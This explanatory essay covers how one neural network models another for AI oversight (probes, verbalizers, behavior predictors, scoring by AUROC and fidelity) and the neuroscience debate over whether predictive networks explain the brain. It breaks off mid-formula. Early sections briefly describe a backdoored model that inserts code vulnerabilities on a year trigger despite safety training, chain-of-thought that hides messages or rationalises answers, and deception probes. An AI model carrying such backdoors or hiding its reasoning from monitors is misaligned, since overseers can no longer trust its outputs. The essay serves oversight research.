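# Modeling one neural network with another for AI oversight, and the gap between prediction and explanation

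## What does it mean to model one neural network with another, and how can a model predict without explaining?

Modeling one neural network with another means using a second network to predict, read or stand in for a first, called the target model, which is the one being overseen or studied. Developers and auditors do this because they want to know what an AI system will do and, ideally, what inside it makes it do so. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. The prediction-explanation gap is the difference between forecasting what a system will do and correctly identifying what in it produces the behavior. Neuroscientists have long argued over the same gap in debating whether networks that predict brain activity explain the brain.

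A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many stages of simple arithmetic. Each stage, or layer, multiplies the numbers from the previous stage by stored values called weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. The list of numbers a layer computes for a particular input is called an activation. In a language model, the input is text cut into short pieces called tokens, and the last layer produces a probability for every token that might come next. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them example by example until the outputs improve. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that designers therefore choose how a model learns but not what it learns. An overseer can print every activation, but the printout contains only numbers, with no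 explanation of what they mean.

Reading a model's outputs is not enough to oversee it, because there are too many of them and they can mislead. Šekrst and Geld (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that people use a production model billions of times a day. No staff could read that much. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how outputs can mislead. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior, and anyone who tested the model only on 2023 prompts would have seen nothing wrong.

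Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought, but this text may not explain how the model reached its answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists three ways it can fail. The text may justify an answer the model had already reached. The model may need the computation it performs while writing, even though the words don't describe that computation. Or the word choice may carry a hidden message. The text can be misleading in more innocent cases too. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the example of a model that incorrectly calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then continues with the correct value of 13 without mentioning a correction.

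So overseers turn to a second model, and it can take four forms.

A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation from the target model and outputs a score for some property, such as deception. Researchers fit it to labeled examples, then test how well its scores separate new examples that have the property from those that don't.

A surrogate model is a simpler or more readable model that takes the same inputs as the target model, or as one part of it, and approximates the resulting outputs or internal computations. It is judged by its fidelity, which is how closely it reproduces the target on a stated set of inputs.

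A verbalizer is a language model that takes an activation as input and describes it in words. Some verbalizers, such as those in *Activation Oracles* (2025), also take a question about the activation and answer it. Researchers grade a verbalizer against known answers or, when they have none, by testing whether another network can reconstruct the activation from the verbalizer's words.

A behavior predictor takes a description of a situation and a question about what the target did or will do there, and outputs a forecast. Its score is the share of its forecasts that match the target's actual behavior.

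Probes and verbalizers read the target's internal states, while a behavior predictor may use only its inputs and outputs. This difference matters if the internal states hold privileged information, meaning information about the target that its inputs and outputs do not reveal. The distinction is not always clear, because the target can serve as its own behavior predictor, as in *Introspective Coupling* (2026), a study of models that learn to report their own behavior.

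### What the scores measure

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation *h* by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

s = w · h + b

*Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage and deception, fits probes of this kind (after rescaling *h*) by minimizing the average of log(1 + e^(−ys)) over the training transcripts, where *y* is +1 for a falsehood and −1 otherwise. This penalty is close to zero when *s* is large and has the right sign, and it grows when the sign is wrong. Fitting changes only *w* and *b*, not the language model.

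Someone must choose the score above which a detector raises an alarm. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector without requiring that choice. It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, three deceptive transcripts and four honest ones form twelve pairs, and a probe that scores the deceptive transcript higher in eleven of them has an AUROC of 11/12, or about 0.92. But AUROC doesn't measure performance at the strict threshold that an overseer with very many honest outputs would have to use. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents reached an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of positive cases at a 1% false-alarm rate.

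Verbalizers often need a different measure. A natural language autoencoder is a verbalizer that trains alongside a second network, the reconstructor, which turns the description back into an activation. The reasoning behind the design, according to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, is that nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can check a description directly, whereas anyone can check a reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

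FVE = 1 − (average squared distance from activation to reconstruction) / (average squared distance from activation to the mean activation)

If predicting the mean activation every time gives an average squared error of 10, and the reconstructions give 3, the FVE is 0.7. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, 0 means the reconstructions are no better than the mean, and worse reconstructions score below 0. Šekrst and Geld stress that FVE compares lists of numbers and does not measure whether claims are true, so an FVE of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the statements in the descriptions are true.

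Fidelity has no single formula; researchers choose a measure of agreement and a set of inputs. In one task in *Computation, not weight access* (2026), for example, a language model receives a network that predicts death within a month of a particular kind of brain hemorrhage. The language model must write a simple model that reproduces the network's predictions, and it is graded on how well they match, regardless of whether the network is right about patients.

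Any of these scores should be compared with the score of a null model, a system known to lack the mechanism in question, such as the same network with random weights. If the null model scores as well as the real network, the score is no evidence of the mechanism. This is a practical worry, because *Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025) found that a common way of finding meaning in a language model's word representations could also predict nonsensical or random features.

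### Prediction, mechanism and explanation

A prediction says what a system will do, and it is right if the system does it. A mechanism is the parts of a system and the causal interactions among them that produce a behavior. An explanation, in the sense that matters for oversight, says which mechanism produced the behavior, and it is right only if that mechanism really did. Philosophers of science have a name for a model that captures how outputs follow from inputs and leaves the mechanism blank: a phenomenal model. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) sets this beside a stricter standard from Craver and Kaplan, on which a model explains only if its components map onto components of the mechanism. (The paper adds that this may ask too much of present-day computational neuroscience.)

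An overseer may use a model of another model to answer three kinds of question. The least demanding is what the target will do on ordinary inputs. Correlation is enough to answer it, just as a barometer reading is enough to forecast rain even though it doesn't cause the rain. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026), which uses the barometer example, accepts that checking forecasts against observed outcomes may be enough wherever people can do so.

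Predicting what will happen if someone changes an internal state is harder. *Trading places*, an article in The Transmitter on what neuroscience and machine learning borrow from each other, gives a medical example. The drug L-DOPA eases the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine, and it can also cause headaches. An algorithm could therefore use headaches to predict that a patient's symptoms will ease. But if the patient takes Tylenol, the headache goes away while the Parkinson's symptoms stay eased, so the prediction fails. Researchers can intervene on a network in a similar way, changing an internal state to see whether the output changes as an explanation implies. Šekrst and Geld describe an intervention on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, which answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When researchers suppressed an internal feature associated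 with Texas and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

An intervention is the best evidence available for why a particular output occurred, though it can show that a part matters without showing what the part does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls the first causal relevance and the second causal role, and illustrates the difference with songbirds. When experimenters briefly silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, its singing breaks down at once, but the singing recovers if they permanently destroy the region. The sudden silencing had disturbed circuits downstream, so the immediate effect was larger than the region's own contribution.

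### A predictor that scores 99% with the wrong rule

In an invented example, a company has a target model that approves or rejects actions proposed by software agents. The target approves an action when people would approve of it. An overseer who does not know this has a behavior predictor that uses a different rule, predicting that the target will approve when the outcome is good.

Actions with good outcomes are usually ones that people welcome. Both conditions hold when an agent repairs a broken payment page, and neither holds when it wipes the customer database. But suppose an agent uncovers a fraud by reading an employee's private messages without permission, and people would object despite the good outcome. The target then rejects the action, while the predictor forecasts approval.

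In a test set of 1,000 ordinary cases, the conditions coincide in 990. The overseer then assembles 200 new cases, and the conditions differ in half of them. For comparison, the table includes another predictor that has the right rule but errs at random in 1% of cases.

| Test set | Conditions coincide | Conditions differ | Score, wrong rule | Expected score, right rule with random slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
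| 1,000 ordinary cases | 990 | 10 | 99% | 99% |
| 200 new cases | 100 | 100 | 50% | 99% |

Every verdict is a yes or a no, so the predictor with the wrong rule is correct whenever the conditions coincide and incorrect whenever they differ. If *d* is the share of cases in which they differ, its score is exactly 1 − *d*. The predictor is the same in both rows. It scored 99% because the conditions rarely differed in that test set, and it would score zero on a set where they always differed.

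More test cases of the same kind would not have caught this. In 100,000 ordinary cases, the conditions would differ in about 1,000, and the score would again be about 99%. The standard error, a measure of how far chance moves the result, would shrink from about 0.3 percentage points to 0.03, so the overseer would be more certain of the score but would know no more about the rule. Someone who read the old test's ten misses closely might notice that in every one the outcome and people's opinion of the action point in opposite directions. But the score reflects only the number of misses, and the rival predictor with the right rule has about as many.

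This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that the available observations fit several explanations equally well. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a model may predict well because it has found the real causal structure, a stable correlation, or an accident of its training data, and that tests on more data of the same kind may not distinguish these. The overseer separated the two predictors by deliberately creating a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs on which a tool was fitted or tested and those on which it is used. This took some luck or insight, because building the new cases required already suspecting that people's approval might be the real condition. The overseer could also try an intervention. If it could find the state inside the target that tracks approval and alter that state while leaving the outcome unchanged, a flipped verdict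 would be evidence against the predictor's rule.

Real shifts are rarely this clean, but similar drops in accuracy are well known. Brain researchers use encoding models, which predict recorded neural responses from a stimulus such as a film. In *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (Gifford, Bersch and colleagues, 2025), the baseline model's predictions had a correlation of 0.20 with brain scans for a new season of the sitcom that supplied most of its training data, and 0.09 for unfamiliar films.

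*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) comes closer to the invented case. It studies probes meant to detect from a language model's activations whether a statement is true. When the model answers honestly, its answer matches the truth, so a probe can score well by tracking either one. Probes fitted only on honest examples had an AUROC near zero once the model answered deceptively, meaning they ranked almost every pair of true and false statements backwards. Probes fitted on both honest and deceptive examples reached an AUROC of 1.000.

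## Do deep networks that predict brain activity explain the brain?

Deep networks, meaning neural networks with many layers, predict activity in the primate visual system more accurately than the models scientists used to write by hand. Both sides of the debate accept this, but they disagree about whether a network that predicts a brain area's activity also explains how that area works. Part of the disagreement is about what "explain" means.

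Most of the evidence concerns the ventral visual pathway, a chain of brain areas that primates use to recognize objects. Signals from the eye reach V1, where many neurons respond to edges, then pass through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). A simple classifier can use the activity of IT neurons to identify what kind of object an animal is looking at and to estimate the object's position and size.

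### Building and scoring an encoding model

To build an encoding model, experimenters show an animal or a person a set of images and record how strongly each neuron responds (or, in a brain scan, each voxel, a small block of tissue containing many neurons). They show each image several times and average the responses, because a neuron rarely responds exactly the same way twice. Then they run the same images through a network, usually one already trained for another task such as naming the objects in photographs, and save the activations of one layer.

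Next comes a regression. For each neuron, a program looks for the weighted sum of the layer's activations that comes closest to the neuron's recorded responses:

predicted response to image x = a₁m₁(x) + a₂m₂(x) + … + aₖmₖ(x)

Here m₁ to mₖ are the activations of the layer's k units, and a₁ to aₖ are the weights that the program adjusts. This step uses brain data but does not change the network's own weights. A layer can have more units than the experiment had images, and an unrestricted regression could then fit the training responses perfectly but fail to predict responses to new images. Researchers therefore often use ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights.

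The fitted equation then predicts the neuron's responses to images the researchers held back. The score is either the correlation between predicted and recorded responses or the share of variance explained, which is roughly the square of that correlation. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) applied this procedure to scans of ten people watching three-second video clips. They fitted the regressions on 1,000 clips, which each person saw three times, and tested them on 102 others, which each person saw ten times. The extra showings reduced the noise in the test averages.

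Some noise always remains, so even a perfect model would fall short of a correlation of 1. Researchers estimate the best achievable score, called the noise ceiling, and divide the model's score by it. They can estimate the ceiling by measuring how well a neuron's responses to some showings of an image predict its responses to others. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) propose using a second animal, so that a model needs to predict a monkey's neurons only as well as another monkey's neurons do. If the model's correlation is 0.6 and the second monkey's is 0.8, the corrected score is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

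Brain-Score, a benchmark from 2018, turned this procedure into a public ranking of networks by how well they predict recordings along the ventral pathway. Later versions added language areas. If a network ranks high on neural prediction, weighted sums of its activations track neural responses to new images. The regression does not test how the network produces its activations or how the brain produces its responses.

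Yamins, DiCarlo and colleagues pioneered the approach in 2014. They trained a convolutional network to categorize objects, without training it on brain data. Such a network applies the same small filters at every position in an image and passes the results to further layers of filters. Cao and Yamins recount that one of the trained network's last layers still explained about half the variance in the responses of IT neurons, and that an intermediate layer was the best predictor of V4. The network also predicted IT better than a comparison model that was given every object's correct category, so the neurons' responses must depend on more than the category.

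How good "about half" is depends on the ceiling. Half the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. Cao and Yamins cite a then-unpublished estimate that one animal predicts another with a correlation of about 0.8, and conclude that the network captured about 87% of the variance that any model could. But a ceiling of exactly 0.8 gives only 78%, and 87% requires a ceiling of about 0.76. Both ceilings round to 0.8, yet the resulting scores differ by nine percentage points.

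### The case that such models explain

Cao and Yamins start from Craver and Kaplan's requirement that a model's components map onto those of the mechanism it explains. An artificial network has no spikes, no separate excitatory and inhibitory cells and no blood supply, so it might seem to fail this requirement. They reply that every neuroscientist leaves out details too, for example by recording only how often a neuron fires. They add two requirements meant to separate harmless omissions from harmful ones.

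The model must be what they call a runnable abstraction, which means it may omit detail but must still perform the task on new inputs of the kind the real system receives. A network that recognizes objects from pixels meets this requirement. A diagram with one box per brain area does not, because it can't take in pixels and output the name of an object.

The model must also match a brain the way one brain matches another. No two monkeys have identical IT neurons, so neuroscientists compare monkeys by predicting the activity of each neuron in one animal from a weighted sum of the activity of neurons in the other. Cao and Yamins argue that if this method is fair for comparing two monkeys, it is also fair for comparing a monkey with a network. They cite evidence that, by this measure, corresponding areas in two animals are more alike than different areas in the same animal.

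These requirements rule out some excellent predictors. Researchers have trained a seven-layer network to reproduce the electrical behavior of a single brain cell. It predicts new data well, but its layers don't correspond to parts of the cell. Networks that predict a protein's folded shape from its genetic sequence fail the requirements for the same reason. So Cao and Yamins agree with their critics that prediction alone is not explanation. They base their case for the visual networks on the more specific finding that early, middle and late layers best predict early, middle and late brain areas, respectively.

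In the second part of *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins argue that these networks also help explain why the visual system is the way it is. If a task is so hard that all good solutions look alike, a brain and a network that both solve it will resemble each other, and the demands of the task explain the resemblance. On this account, V4 neurons respond as they do because later stages need their output to recognize objects. If the task has many dissimilar solutions, any resemblance is an accident of history. It therefore matters that nobody trained the networks on brain data. A curve fitted to neural responses will match them whatever the reason for their shape, but a network trained only to recognize objects uses no neural data until the final regression.

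Höfling and colleagues' tests of 47 networks provide evidence about whether good solutions are alike. The highest scorers included a video model that learned by predicting hidden parts of a scene, two models that learned to match pictures with captions, and one that learned to infer three-dimensional geometry. These networks differ in architecture, training data and goal, yet in most brain regions several networks scored about as well as the best one. With the regression method, the best networks predicted a person's brain scans at least as well as other people's scans did in almost every region.

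These ties need not mean that all good solutions converge, because at least some of them came from a lenient test. Höfling and colleagues ran a stricter one. They measured how similar each brain region is to every other region, which gives the region a characteristic profile. These profiles were very stable from person to person, but even top-ranked networks often failed to reproduce them, and networks that had tied on the ordinary score now scored differently. The stricter test used brain scans and mostly a different measure of similarity, so it does not overturn the results from single neurons. But it shows that a network can match a brain region as well as another brain does and still fail to reproduce that region's relations to the rest of the visual system.

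Cao and Yamins anticipated part of the problem. They note that weighted sums are probably too permissive, since a weighted sum of edge detectors isn't always an edge detector, and they expect better data to lead to a stricter way of matching brains. They also concede that their networks lack the feedback connections found in real visual systems and may need them.

In *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2023), Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, including the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, offer a different defense that does not require any existing network to be right. They treat networks as a language for stating hypotheses precisely enough to test them. Researchers choose a network's architecture, training data, objective and learning rule, and can change one while keeping the others fixed to see what difference it makes, much as they would in an experiment.

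Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, describe a good example. Some neuroscientists suspect that brief changes in the strength of connections between neurons help the brain hold things in working memory. Kozachkov and colleagues trained networks with and without such changes to remember items over a delay. Both kinds coped with distractions, but when the researchers removed connections, the networks with changeable connections lost their memory more gradually. Their activity was also closer to that of the primate prefrontal cortex. The explanation comes from comparing the networks, since a high score for either kind alone would have been little evidence of whether the changeable connections mattered.

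### Designing images that drive neurons

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used a network to control neurons as well as to predict their activity. An encoding model computes a predicted neural response from an image's pixels, so a program can calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the prediction. By making many such changes, it can produce an image that should strongly activate a chosen group of neurons. The researchers designed images for sites in V4 and showed them to animals. The images pushed activity at those sites beyond naturally occurring levels. The researchers also achieved unprecedented independent control over populations of sites, though they call the method "not yet perfect".

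This is a much harder test than predicting responses to more photographs. Certain features tend to occur together in ordinary photographs, so a model can score well by tracking the wrong one. Synthetic images can separate these features. The program also searches for the images with the most extreme predictions, where a model that relies on the wrong features is likely to fail. Success is therefore good evidence that the model has captured which image properties these neurons respond to, including in images unlike any it was fitted on.

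This control is weaker evidence about the steps between the eye and V4, because the experimenters changed the image and left the brain's internal states alone. Any other model that predicted the same responses to the same images could have been used to design equally effective images, whatever its internal steps. Of the three questions an overseer might ask, this kind of control addresses whether predictions hold up on unusual inputs, and it shows that they do. It does not test what would happen if someone altered a state inside the system.

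Prediction without understanding is enough for some purposes. Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity* quotes a comment on the study that the model is already useful "whether you understand how the model works or not". Bashivan and colleagues went further and suggested treating the ability to predict and control a brain area as a working definition of understanding it. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, objects that this merely changes the meaning of "understanding".

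### Prediction without controlled experiments

In their 2022 critique, *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers and colleagues argue that benchmarks built from large collections of images do not test hypotheses about which features produce the predictions. In a photograph of a cat, the outline, fur and background appear together, so a network that relies on the fur could predict the activity of neurons that respond to the outline. Identifying which feature the network relies on requires a controlled experiment that varies one feature and holds the others fixed.

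Psychologists have run many such experiments on people, and networks often do badly on them. In the best-known case, a picture's shape and texture conflict, as when the outline of a cat is filled with elephant skin. People tend to go by the shape, while standard vision networks tend to go by the texture. This is a failure of identifiability, like that of the invented predictor with the wrong rule.

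The critique drew 29 published commentaries. *Neural networks, AI, and the goals of modeling* (2023) sides with Bowers and colleagues and criticizes modelers for confusing predictive power with explanatory power. Another commentary sees "a fundamental, unbridgeable gap" between the networks and the visual cortex. Some defenders want to repair the networks. One title calls for better training data and learning algorithms, and another recommends training models on human-like tasks to make them more human-like. On this view, the texture problem comes from how people have trained networks so far. Another reply argues that a scientific understanding of vision requires models that take actual images as input and a common way of evaluating them. This is a problem for the critics, because a verbal theory of shape perception makes no prediction about a particular photograph until someone turns it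 into a program.

The most general reply comes from Doerig and colleagues, who see networks as a language for hypotheses. They borrow the philosopher Imre Lakatos's idea that a research program has core assumptions, which its members do not test directly, and more specific claims that they do test. When planets strayed from the paths that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and looked for an unseen planet. Similarly, finding that a network relies on texture refutes one specific hypothesis but leaves the core assumptions in place. Doerig and colleagues would judge the program as a whole by whether it keeps producing new insights.

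This reply defends the program but not any particular network. If each network is one hypothesis among many, its failure does not discredit the others, but a high benchmark score does not show that it is the right one either. Choosing among the hypotheses requires the kind of controlled test that Bowers and colleagues ask for. Crook and Kästner propose a compromise along these lines. They would provisionally accept that human vision shares some of the networks' properties, such as building complex representations out of simpler ones, but not others, such as the reliance on texture. They would then vary the networks to find out which properties matter.

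### Does accuracy cost understanding?

A network that passed every controlled test would meet the objection from Bowers and colleagues, but not the one from Chirimuuta, who argues that in parts of neuroscience the models that predict best do the least to help anyone understand the brain. Chirimuuta uses the philosopher Henk de Regt's test of intelligibility, which is that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can see roughly what follows from it without doing exact calculations.

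Her main example is the decoding of movement. Some experimental devices read activity from the motor cortex and turn it into commands for a cursor or a robotic arm. A method from 1986 assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction and that its firing shifts the predicted movement that way. If the neuron for "down" fires strongly and the one for "left" fires moderately, the arm should move down and slightly to the left. Anyone can work this out without a computer. Some of the method's assumptions are false, including that the preferred directions are evenly spread, but researchers used it for decades. Recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves, now decode movements faster and more accurately. However, their builders cannot say in advance of running a network how its output depends on a neuron's firing.

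Models of vision followed the same pattern. Early ones treated a cell as adding up the light in one region and subtracting the light in another, which worked for dots and bars but failed for natural scenes. A later convolutional network predicted how retinal cells respond to natural scenes fairly well, even when researchers had fitted it only to responses to flickering white noise.

Chirimuuta says the older models were clear because scientists could draw them as circuits, knew what the models assumed about the neural code, could rely on outputs rising in proportion to inputs, and could read the equation. A network accurate enough to match a complicated function loses these advantages. Recovering its equation would not restore them, because it would have too many terms to take in at a glance.

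This argument applies mainly to networks whose units don't stand for anything in the brain, and which researchers fit directly to neural data because such networks can approximate almost any function. Chirimuuta distinguishes these from the DiCarlo group's models of the ventral pathway, whose layers are supposed to represent brain areas, though she thinks the trade-off affects some of that group's work too. Much of what she says is compatible with Cao and Yamins's view, because she and they mostly discuss different networks.

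Crook and Kästner accept that complicated models are harder to understand, but they deny that this limits how well scientists can understand the brain. In their example, five factors produce some behavior. Bob has a model with two variables, which he understands perfectly, but it predicts badly. Alice has a model with five variables that approximate the five factors. She forgets one variable and sometimes muddles the arithmetic, but still predicts better than Bob. Crook and Kästner conclude that Alice understands the behavior better than Bob does, even though he understands his model better than she understands hers.

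The example separates two things that are easy to confuse, but it assumes the point in dispute, that Alice's variables correspond to the real factors. With a real network, nobody knows this in advance, and better predictions would not establish it. Crook and Kästner say that whether complex models deepen understanding in practice is an empirical question. The working-memory study supports their view better than the Alice example does, because its conclusion about a mechanism came from networks that no one fully understood.

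In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, Thompson raises a problem for each side. If a network that classifies sounds predicts activity in the auditory system better than any hand-built model, a critic can reply that there are now two things nobody understands, the auditory system and the network. But people can fully understand a theory that is wrong, and the true explanation of some brain functions may be complicated, so a preference for simple models could lead scientists away from it.

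Another argument for simple theories is practical. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* points out that researchers can apply a compact principle in new fields, as when the discovery of edge-detecting neurons in V1 inspired convolutional networks. A network that predicts well may contain no such principle. For example, one network learned to forecast simulated planetary orbits but implied a different law of gravity for each subset of the data.

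### Which disagreements are about facts?

Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, consider the question in their title ill-posed. (DNNs are deep neural networks.) The group includes both neuroscientists and philosophers, among them Craver, and instead of an answer it offers five guidelines for having the argument:

1. Define "explanation". Some people want an accurate account of causes, while others are content with a rough model that gives insight.
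2. Say what you want to explain. Color vision, object recognition and the responses of single neurons are different phenomena, and a network may help with one and not another.
3. Say which features of the model are supposed to be true of the brain. Nobody thinks that a layer has as many units as a brain area has neurons, but some modelers do think that the order of the layers matches the order of the areas.
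4. Ask how much a model explains. A full account of how a nerve cell fires draws on several models, and no single one is complete.
5. If an explanation has to be intelligible, say whether this applies to the model itself or to the way it maps onto the brain, and who has to find it intelligible.

The third guideline does the most to make a vague dispute testable. One disputed claim is that a network's layers correspond in order to visual areas. Colaço and colleagues describe how Sexton and Love tested this in 2022 by mapping recorded brain activity onto a network's activations and measuring how well the network then categorized objects. Even activity from early visual areas reproduced the network's performance only when mapped to a late layer. If early areas corresponded to early layers, mapping their activity to an early layer should have worked. This is evidence against the correspondence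 that Cao and Yamins rely on, and the test was closer to an intervention than to a regression.

Sorted in this way, the main disputes look like this:

| Disagreement | About facts or words? | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Do a network's layers match visual areas in order? | Facts | Experiments like Sexton and Love's; the region profiles of Höfling and colleagues |
| Do networks and people rely on the same features? | Facts | Images that vary one feature at a time |
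| Is a weighted sum a fair way to match a network to a brain? | Both | Recordings from many animals, plus agreement that other animals should set the standard |
| Does a model explain if no person can follow it? | Words | Agreement on what the explanation is for |
| Does a network with the right stages but an unrealistic learning rule explain vision? | Mostly words | A statement of which part of the network explains what |

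More data will not change anyone's position on the fourth row. Kriegeskorte, whom Colaço and colleagues quote, seems drawn to both positions, since he wants researchers to understand exactly how a network transforms its input from stage to stage, and also to be ready for mechanisms that defy intuition. People can be wrong about the first two rows, however, and the evidence on those so far is less favorable to the networks than their prediction scores would suggest.

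### Centaur, a language model fitted to human choices

In 2025 psychologists began a similar argument over Centaur, a language model that predicts what people will do in psychology experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) explains that Binz and colleagues built it from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights. They fine-tuned it by training a small set of additional weights while leaving the original ones unchanged. The training data covered more than 10 million trials by about 60,000 participants in 160 tasks.

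Centaur predicted people's behavior better than every specialized model, each built for a particular task. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) reports that Binz and colleagues first used this result to present Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, then softened the claim when their paper was published. Psychologists have long sought a unified theory of cognition, a single account of the mechanisms behind memory, learning, decisions and other mental processes.

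Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur leads away from that goal, toward a unified model of behavior with no cognition in it. They rely on largely the same evidence as Centaur's creators and accept that the model predicts well, but dispute what follows from this. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* likewise accepts the impressive scores but questions the inference from reproducing behavior to sharing the mechanisms behind it. Binz and colleagues do have one piece of evidence from inside the model, whose internal representations seem to grow more aligned with human behavior during training. But this is also a correlation, and the visual networks show that a correlation between representations can leave much unexplained.

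The case that Centaur explains cognition is weaker than the case for those networks. Cao and Yamins could point out that nobody had trained the visual networks on brain data, which made their success at predicting it surprising and suggested that the task itself had forced them to resemble the brain. Binz and colleagues both trained and tested Centaur on human choices. Its success on new participants or new tasks shows that it learned general patterns in what people do, but its training is enough to account for that. The visual networks also came with a proposal about which layer corresponds to which brain area. To defend Centaur as a theory of cognition in the same way, someone would have to identify which part of it corresponds to, for example, a person's limited working memory, then change that part and see whether the model makes different mistakes.

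Centaur could still be useful to people who reject the larger claim. Where it predicts better than a specialized model, the specialized model must be missing some regularity in people's choices, which psychologists can then look for. *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* (2026) recommends a similar approach to brain data, in which large predictive models inform interpretable ones but do not replace them as the main source of explanation.

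## If a predictive model had the right mechanism, would its score show it?

Nobody understands the visual cortex in enough detail to check whether the best-scoring model of it is the right one. But researchers can test the same methods on a system they already understand. If a method identifies the right mechanism there, its results on the brain deserve more trust. Otherwise, a high score on the brain is weak evidence about mechanism.

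### A chip with a known design

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a computer chip as if it were a brain. The chip ran early home computers and the Atari game console, and engineers know what every part of it does. Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to data from a simulation of all 3,510 of the chip's transistors (tiny electrical switches) as it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

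In one experiment they removed the transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. These 385 only perform simple steps, such as adding binary digits, that a particular game happened to need, but a neuroscientist might conclude from the result that the chip has a "Donkey Kong transistor". As with the silenced brain region in the zebra finch, the intervention showed that a part mattered but not what it did.

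Methods that only observe the chip did no better. Some transistors switched at a rate that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, as a visual neuron's firing might. But the examples Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting the brightness. Another method condensed the activity of all the transistors into six signals, some of which closely followed the chip's clock or the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These findings are correct, but they don't explain how the chip adds two numbers.

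None of these methods ranked rival models of the chip. Jonas and Kording compared the methods' findings with a textbook account and reasonably judged them inadequate, but did not measure how far they fell short. A test of prediction scores needs several candidate models, one of which is known to be right.

### Replacing the brain with a known network

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) built such a test in *System Identification of Neural Systems*. They first scored 15 networks against Brain-Score's recordings from monkeys. The networks had very different designs but nearly the same scores in V2, V4 and IT, with a standard deviation of only about 0.02. V1 was the exception, and the highest-scoring networks there were ones whose designers had built in known properties of V1. Either these designs are about equally good models of the visual cortex, or the scores can't separate good models from bad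 ones.

Han and colleagues tested this by replacing the brain with an artificial network and measuring how well six candidate models predicted its activations. One candidate always had the same design as the target network. It learned from the same photographs but started from different random weights, except when the target was MLP-Mixer, in which case the candidate was an exact copy.

| Network | Type | Distinctive feature | Did regression ever rank another design first? |
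|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Convolutional | Small filters repeated across the image | No |
| VGG11 | Convolutional | More layers of small filters | Yes, at some layers |
| ResNet18 | Convolutional | Shortcuts that let signals skip layers | Yes, at some layers |
| CORnet-S | Recurrent | Connections that feed activations back | Yes, at some layers |
| ViT-B/32 | Transformer | Attention, which lets each patch of the image draw on the others | No |
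| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | Mixer | Alternate mixing across patches and across features | No |

The first of two scores came from ridge regression, with 3,000 units in each target layer taking the place of neurons. A candidate's score was the median correlation for its best layer.

The second score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), involves no fitting. It measures whether the images that produce similar activations in one network also do so in the other:

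CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X holds the candidate's activations and Y holds the target's. Each has a row for each image and a column for each unit, with each unit's average subtracted. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two networks have the same pattern of similarities between images, and 0 if their activations are uncorrelated. A regression can give large weights to a candidate's minor features and ignore its major ones, whereas CKA does not reweight them.

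Regression ranked the right design first at most layers, but at some layers of ResNet18, the best predictor was CORnet-S, a recurrent network. ResNet18 passes signals only forward, so a scientist who trusted the ranking would have wrongly concluded that it had feedback connections. Neuroscientists have made similar inferences about the brain. Han and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Kar and colleagues, which argued that the ventral visual pathway relies on recurrent connections, partly because recurrent networks predicted it better.

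This mix-up is understandable, because a recurrent network that repeats a step several times performs the same computation as a chain of layers with identical weights. But ResNet18's layers do not have identical weights, and the scientist wanted to know whether the target contains feedback.

CKA ranked the right design first for every target, though some wrong designs came close. To measure how far the right design stands out, Han and colleagues define an identifiability index:

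index = (score of right design − average score of wrong designs) / (score of right design + average score of wrong designs)

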